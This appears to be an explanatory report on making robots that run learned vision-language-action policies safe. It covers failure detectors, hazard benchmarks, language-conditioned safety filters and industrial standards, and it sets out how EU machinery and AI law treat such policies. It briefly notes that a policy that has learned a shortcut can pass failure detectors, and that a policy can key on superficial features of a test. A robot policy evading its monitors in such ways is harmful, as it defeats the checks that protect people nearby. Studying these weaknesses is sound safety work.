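A filter enforces limits that engineers have stated, but a robot can fail without breaking any of them. A failure detector checks for signs that a run is going wrong, so that the robot can stop, go back or ask for help.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for vision-language-action models that uses the policy's internal activations to compute a single score for how likely it is to fail. The detector was trained on successful and failed runs, then tested on tasks it had not seen. *SAFE* found that the internal signs of failure were similar across tasks, so a maker might not have to train a new detector for each one.

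Other detectors need no examples of failure, so a maker doesn't have to cause any. Agia looks for inconsistent plans. A policy such as π0.7 plans a new chunk of movements before the robot has finished the previous one, so consecutive plans overlap. If they contain very different arm movements for the same moment, the robot may be behaving erratically. Agia also uses a vision-language model to detect when a robot moves smoothly but makes no progress. A policy that has learned a shortcut could pass both checks, because it may carry out the wrong action consistently and without delay.

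Many developers use conformal prediction to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm, setting the threshold from a sample of successful runs. Suppose the cup robot's maker records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and uses the 95th-lowest as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent on average.

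This calculation doesn't require any assumption about how the detector works, but it doesn't measure how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that produced random scores would have the same limit on false alarms. The limit might not hold in lamplight if the maker recorded its 99 runs in daylight.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports results for FAIL-Detect, a method that learns only from successful runs. Its best balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successful runs in which it stays silent. Many combinations would produce 76 per cent. For example, a detector with false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs would catch 57 per cent of failures, because

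$$\frac{0.57 + 0.95}{2} = 0.76.$$

Suppose a robot does 500 tasks a day and fails at five of them. This detector would catch about three of the failures and raise about 25 false alarms, so nine in ten alarms would be false. A family might soon ignore the alarms or switch the detector off.

Detection also has to come early enough to prevent harm. FAIL-Detect's average detection time was shorter than the time a successful run takes. That may be early enough to stop a robot from putting a cup in the wrong place, but a gripper can close on a finger in a fraction of a second. For that hazard, the maker needs a limit on force or a filter that acts at every step.

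### Hazards that depend on what things are

Limits on distance and force don't help with hazards such as bleach poured into a mug. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides paired tests for such hazards. Both tests in a pair require the same skill in similar scenes, but one instruction is safe and the other is dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove.

A robot that fails to put a power bank on a stove may have refused, or it may just be clumsy. The pairs help tell these apart, because clumsiness is a less likely explanation if the robot regularly succeeds with the tray. In simulation, the team also recorded whether the robot reached a point where the dangerous result was imminent, even if it then dropped the object. When told to insert something into an electrical outlet, one model succeeded slightly less often than another (34 against 36 per cent) but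 reached that point more often (62 against 46 per cent). Counting only completed hazards would have wrongly made the first model look safer.

Chen and colleagues trained four models only on safe tasks. As the models became more skilful at these, they also became better at the dangerous ones. The team then tested π0 on a real arm, using a soft mannequin in place of a baby and 100 trials per condition. It compared ordinary training with training that included examples of refusal, in which the robot approaches the object and then returns to its starting position:

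| Task completed | Safe version, safe training only | Dangerous version, safe training only | Safe version, refusals added | Dangerous version, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
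| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Here the training data had a very large effect, which supports the view that developers should treat data as requirements. Someone listed the hazards and made sure the dataset contained the right response to each.

However, the refusal examples came from the same system of paired scenarios as the tests, so the result gives little evidence of how the models would handle hazards that nobody listed. Chen and colleagues also warn that the models may recognise superficial features of the dangerous tasks. For example, a robot could learn to refuse anything that involves an outlet without learning why outlets are dangerous. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded very similar, such as handing different objects to a baby.

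The team also tried leaving the policy unchanged and using a separate vision-language model to classify each task as safe or dangerous. The robot stayed still if the model classified the task as dangerous. On average across the seven types of hazard, the model caught 77 per cent of dangerous tasks and wrongly stopped 10 per cent of safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard, but also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. It caught 73 per cent of chemical hazards and none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

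### Filters that take instructions in words

An owner might want to tell the robot's filter what to avoid. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a separate filter that takes a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle" as input. They did so because they found that adding such a warning to a vision-language-action model's instruction could have little effect on what the model did.

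Their filter uses a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which looks further ahead than the current margin $h$. It estimates the smallest margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $f(s,a)$ is the one that follows action $a$. An arm moving quickly towards a bottle 5 cm away still has a positive margin, but if it can no longer stop in time, $V$ is negative. Computing $V$ exactly is impractical for camera images, so Tabbara and colleagues trained a network to estimate it. If the estimate for a proposed action is too low, the filter looks for a similar action with a higher estimate.

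In a simulated task, a robot had to move a block without hitting the objects named in the sentence. With camera input, the filter reduced the collision rate from 76 to 46 per cent, but the success rate fell from 100 to 40 per cent. The robot still collided in 46 per cent of runs when the team gave the filter the exact positions of all the objects, so the learned estimate of $V$ must have been wrong fairly often. A barrier with an exact formula for $h$ doesn't have this weakness.

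The filter did respond to the words. When the controller deliberately steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched the object named in the sentence in 26 per cent of runs and an unnamed one in 74 per cent. With objects that the filter hadn't seen in training, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so it hardly distinguished between named and unnamed objects. Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter provides no guarantees.

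They also asked 11 vision-language models to judge from images whether a robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The best overall, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4 per cent of violations and 95.2 per cent of safe situations. Four others raised no false alarms but missed almost every violation, so a maker that looked only at false alarms might have chosen one of them.

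### Training for safety compared with enforcing it

Developers can also build safety into the policy through reinforcement learning. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, generates many dangerous situations and trains the policy to handle them. Methods like this usually reward the robot for completing its task but limit the average cost of unsafe behaviour:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le b,$$

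where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected cost and $b$ is the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a limit of 0.01 collisions per run still allows a collision in one run out of 100. Hu and colleagues object that nothing in such a policy enforces a limit while the robot runs, so its safety depends on how well it generalises to new situations.

Huang and colleagues directly compared collision rates with and without the filter, though their policies learned from demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning. Without the filter, the π0.5 policies that had learned the sponge task from more varied demonstrations collided in 20 to 35 per cent of runs with familiar obstacles and 50 to 65 per cent with unfamiliar ones. With the filter, they never collided. Oddly, the policy that had learned from routes around obstacles collided more often than the one whose demonstrations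 contained no obstacle in the path, although with 20 runs each this could be chance.

For hazards that depend on meaning, the evidence so far favours training the policy over checking it from outside. In tests by Chen and colleagues, training on refusals almost eliminated dangerous actions on the real arm, while their external judge missed nearly a quarter of the hazards in simulation. The maker of the cup robot would probably do best to enforce limits on distance, speed and force from outside the policy, train the policy to refuse the dangerous instructions it can list, and add a judge to catch some of the others.

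Several safeguards help much more if they fail for different reasons, as the two protection systems at Sizewell B do. Suppose the cup robot's policy fails to notice a child's hand once in 100 times, and so does its filter. If these failures are independent, both will miss the hand once in

$$100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$$

times. But if both use the same camera and low sun blinds it, they may miss the same hand, and the combined rate could be close to one in 100. A separate sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive skin on the gripper, could therefore protect the child better than a second network that looks at the same picture.

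## What standards and law ask of a learned robot

Robot standards also rely mainly on safeguards that work independently of the software choosing the robot's movements. EU product law states safety requirements in general terms and leaves most technical detail to standards bodies. Once the European Commission has formally listed a standard as harmonised, regulators presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker can use another method but has to justify it. Many of the standards a learned robot needs are still drafts.

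### Limits that work whatever the task

ISO (2025) revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, partly to clarify its requirements for functional safety, which is protection that depends on a control system working correctly. The United States adopted the previous edition as its own standard, R15.06, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that work to adopt the new one had begun.

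ISO 10218 has separate clauses for safety functions, including emergency stops, speed-limit monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. A task program, whether written by hand or learned, can command a fast movement, but the monitoring function stops the arm if it exceeds the speed limit. An engineer can check this function without knowing why the program commanded the movement. The standard therefore applies the specification view to everything around the policy.

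Engineers can also show that such a function is dependable by a method that doesn't work for a policy. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. One common grade, performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years with one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the parts' known failure rates, and often use two channels that check each other. A neural network's mistakes don't come from parts wearing out, and two copies of the same network would make the same mistake.

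ISO 10218 offers two main ways for a moving robot to share space with people. The first, speed and separation monitoring, stops the arm before anyone can touch it. Suppose a person approaches at speed $v_h$ while the arm moves at $v_r$. The safety system takes time $t_r$ to react, and the arm then takes time $t_s$ to stop and covers a distance $b$. In simplified form, the system must react when the person is still

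$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + c$$

away, where $c$ allows for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it. Engineers usually assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.2, and $c$ is 20 cm, then

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.88 \text{ metres}.$$

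Slowing the arm to 0.25 metres per second and cutting its stopping time to 0.05 seconds still leaves a separation distance of about 47 cm. Someone who kept reaching for clean cups would repeatedly stop the robot.

The second method, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force so that it doesn't injure anyone. This suits the cup robot better. But a gentle push can still hurt someone if the gripper is holding a broken glass or a cup of hot tea. For this reason, ISO stresses that engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. An application includes the gripper, the objects and the task. A robot that runs a vision-language-action model may get a new task every time someone speaks to it, so its maker can't validate every application before selling the robot.

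ISO 10218 also assumes a workplace that admits only working adults. Its scope (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. The cup robot's maker would have to consult ISO 13482, which covers service robots and includes conditions for physical contact with people. In June 2026, ISO listed a replacement for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as a final draft awaiting approval.

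### Why cutting the power doesn't make a humanoid safe

If someone presses the emergency stop on a fixed arm, its brakes can hold it still without power. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so it may fall over when the power goes off. As a rough guide to the danger, the top of a rigid rod 1.7 metres long that tips over from upright hits the floor at

$$\sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.7} \approx 7 \text{ metres per second},$$

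or about 25 km an hour. A real humanoid would buckle at the knees and fall differently, but nobody would want to be underneath it.

A safer stop keeps the motors running until the robot has sat or knelt, then cuts the power. The balance controller must therefore work during the emergency. If that controller is a learned network, it becomes part of the safety function, and engineers can no longer separate the two as ISO 10218 does.

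ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means and need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, which is several stages before publication. This part covers the robot itself, and a later part will cover the robot's use in a particular workplace. Neither part would apply in a home.

BSI, the British standards body, explains that existing standards leave a gap because ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. A separate standard for industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots, and it was still a working draft when ISO listed it. European standards bodies plan to adopt ISO 25785-1, and the Serbian body's project page, ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1*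 (2026), links it to the EU's Machinery Regulation. Until they do, the maker of a factory humanoid has no dedicated safety standard to follow.

### Standards for the learned part

Standards for cars cover the learned component in more detail. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, requires each project to make its own argument that its AI is safe. ISO (2024) took this approach because it considered AI too varied and changeable for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk.

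The document requires developers to look for gaps and errors in their datasets and work out whether these could make the system break a safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements to prevent such failures, and trace each one to a safety requirement.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies this to the stop-sign detector from the AMLAS guidance. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of camera frames, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It may report a nonexistent sign in at most about 1 per cent of frames. At ten frames a second, that allows one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the car can be safe only if another program compares several frames before the car brakes.

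One data requirement asks for samples of every viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The values that Hawkins lists give

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations, so a single image of each for all 43 types of sign would take 74,304 images. The original dataset has about 52,000, though some combinations may not be viable and the team merged some rare types of sign. The check that Hawkins describes looks at how the features are distributed, so it could miss a gap such as a damaged sign in rain and fog.

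Functional safety engineers are working on more general rules. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI. AI can be part of a safety function, control equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, or help engineers design safety functions. The cup robot with a conventional force limit is an example of the second. The report describes methods, while its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses. Engineers are to apply TS 22440 together with existing functional safety standards, so it extends the specification view to machine learning. DIN, the German standards body, still listed the first part of TS 22440 as a project in May 2026.

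UL 4600, an American standard mainly for driverless vehicles, requires a complete safety case and an independent assessment. It lists topics that the company must address but doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark. The company must also choose measurements that would reveal, once the vehicles are in use, that a claim in the safety case is false. For example, Waymo could claim that its cars stop for school buses, then count the times they don't. Such measurements are an important check on the written claims but don't replace them.

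The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted aircraft software development to training data under the name "learning assurance". Engineers traditionally draw the development process as a V. They break requirements down on the left, write the code at the bottom and carry out the matching tests on the right. EASA's guidance turns the V into a W by adding a second set of steps for the data and the model:

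1. Developers state what the data must cover and check the data against this.
2. They train the model and verify it on separate data.
3. They convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.

EASA's guidance is the closest official counterpart to what Banks and Ashmore proposed. Besides records of the development process, EASA wants evidence that the model will work on inputs it hasn't seen, which is much harder to supply. The guidance is for models that stop learning before installation, so an airline can't let a model keep learning in flight.

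### Learned safety functions in EU law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms. Makers of most machines can assess them themselves, but six categories require assessment by a third party. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one of these is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in.

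Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a category must present a serious potential risk to be put on this list. It must also meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the existing methods of risk assessment. The EU therefore responds to the lack of an accepted method by requiring an outside assessment. This should catch careless work, but the outside assessors don't have an accepted method either.

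Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the Regulation doesn't give a technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a policy whose parameters stay fixed. Intertek warns that it reaches much further than many engineers assume. A wider reading makes more sense for safety, because a hand detector that has stopped learning can miss a prosthetic hand just as easily as a detector that is still learning.

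The word "safety" matters at least as much. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. A learned detector that stops the arm when it detects a hand clearly performs a safety function, but a policy that moves cups doesn't, even though it could close the gripper on someone's fingers. Under this definition, the third party would have to assess the detector but not the policy.

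The law still partly covers the policy, because the Regulation's general safety requirements apply to the whole machine. One requires that a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. An engineer can define the movement space in centimetres and enforce it with a separate limit, but the task is harder to define. When Generalist's robot took a sheet of paper off a bowl so that it could put the block in, removing the paper could count as part of its task or as something nobody had asked for.

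### What became of the AI Act's data rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to turning the idea of data as requirements into law. For a high-risk system, developers must record where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assume it represents. They must look for gaps, and for biases that could affect people's health and safety. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. These criteria resemble the four qualities in AMLAS. Article 10 sets no numbers, so developers must decide for themselves how many recordings of hands are enough.

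The article was due to apply to high-risk AI in machines, but the EU changed this in July 2026. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amending law moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. The replacement text, quoted in the same source, requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A note by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists data requirements among the duties that the new requirements must reflect. High-risk AI in other products, such as toys, remains under the AI Act and has the same starting date, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

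Industry had asked for the change because makers would otherwise have faced two assessments of the same machine. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical guards, and that workers can die if it fails. Both points can be true, and EUROGIP notes that the effect on safety will depend on what the Commission writes. For up to 18 months after January 2027, makers may have to meet the Regulation's general requirements without any specific ones for training data. In the meantime, they can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but those are also late.

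The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. According to its introduction, an AI system has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks, so systems meant solely for automation or convenience don't qualify. Moving cups is automation, which supports leaving the policy out. But the Act's original definition of a safety component also included components whose failure endangers people, so a maker would be unwise to rely on the introduction alone.

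### Selling the cup robot to a café

Suppose the maker starts selling the cup robot in February 2027 to cafés in the EU, where it will work beside staff and within reach of customers. The Machinery Regulation applies even if each café downloads the policy later, because the definition of machinery includes a machine that lacks only its software.

A version of the robot for families might fall outside the Regulation, which excludes household appliances covered by the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot that puts away cups could arguably count as a household appliance, as a dishwasher does. The maker might therefore have to follow different rules for robots used in home kitchens, where they are most likely to be near small children.

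For the café, it would need roughly the following evidence:

| What the maker has to show | Evidence | Accepted method |
|---|---|---|
| It has found the hazards, including foreseeable misuse | Risk assessment | Yes, though nobody can prove that the list is complete |
| The arm stops in time and limits its force | Measurements and calculated failure rates | Yes |
| A learned detector finds hands often enough | Data requirements, independent tests and a third party's assessment | Only in part, because no standard fixes the amount of data |
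| The robot refuses to pour bleach into a mug | Paired tests of safe and dangerous instructions | None |
| The supplier's pretraining data is suitable | Whatever the supplier discloses | None |
| A retrained policy is still safe | A record of the changes and repeated tests | No agreed rule for which tests to repeat |

Where no harmonised standard covers a requirement, the maker must still address it. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to take the state of science and technology into account. Research on robot policies could therefore matter in court. Researchers have shown that a policy can base its actions on the background, so a maker that never tested its robot with a hand in a new room might find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known of the risk.

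Retraining also fits awkwardly into the law. The Regulation counts a change after sale as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. Retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start doesn't meet this definition, although it can change the robot's behaviour in ways nobody can list beforehand. If a café fine-tuned the policy on its own recordings, the change might count as a substantial modification, and the café could then take on a manufacturer's duties.

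### Does containment leave the learned part unexamined?

Critics can reasonably object that most of these rules cover the rest of the robot but not the learned policy that decides what it does. For example, the cup robot's policy might wait for a hand only when it detects the test kitchen's wallpaper, and the maker could satisfy every clause on stopping distances without discovering this.

Defenders can answer that the rules are meant to limit what the policy can do, which doesn't require understanding it. A fence around an industrial arm protects people from a badly written program even if nobody has read it. Similarly, if the café robot can't press hard enough to injure a finger, the finger is safe regardless of why the robot closed its gripper. This argument works well for force, speed and distance.

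Containment works less well where the safeguard has to be learned, as with a humanoid's balance or the refusal to pour bleach. If the maker lists trained refusals in its risk assessment as a protective measure, the policy performs a safety function under the legal definitions, and a third party may have to assess it. The maker can avoid that assessment by calling the refusals a convenience, but its file then contains a poisoning hazard with no protection against it, and a careful inspector should reject the file.

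The café could avoid the problem by locking the bleach in a cupboard that the robot can't open. The maker would write this condition into the instructions and the operating domain, and nobody would have to assess whether the policy recognises bleach. A family could also lock the bleach away, but a café can train its staff to do so and check the cupboard every evening.
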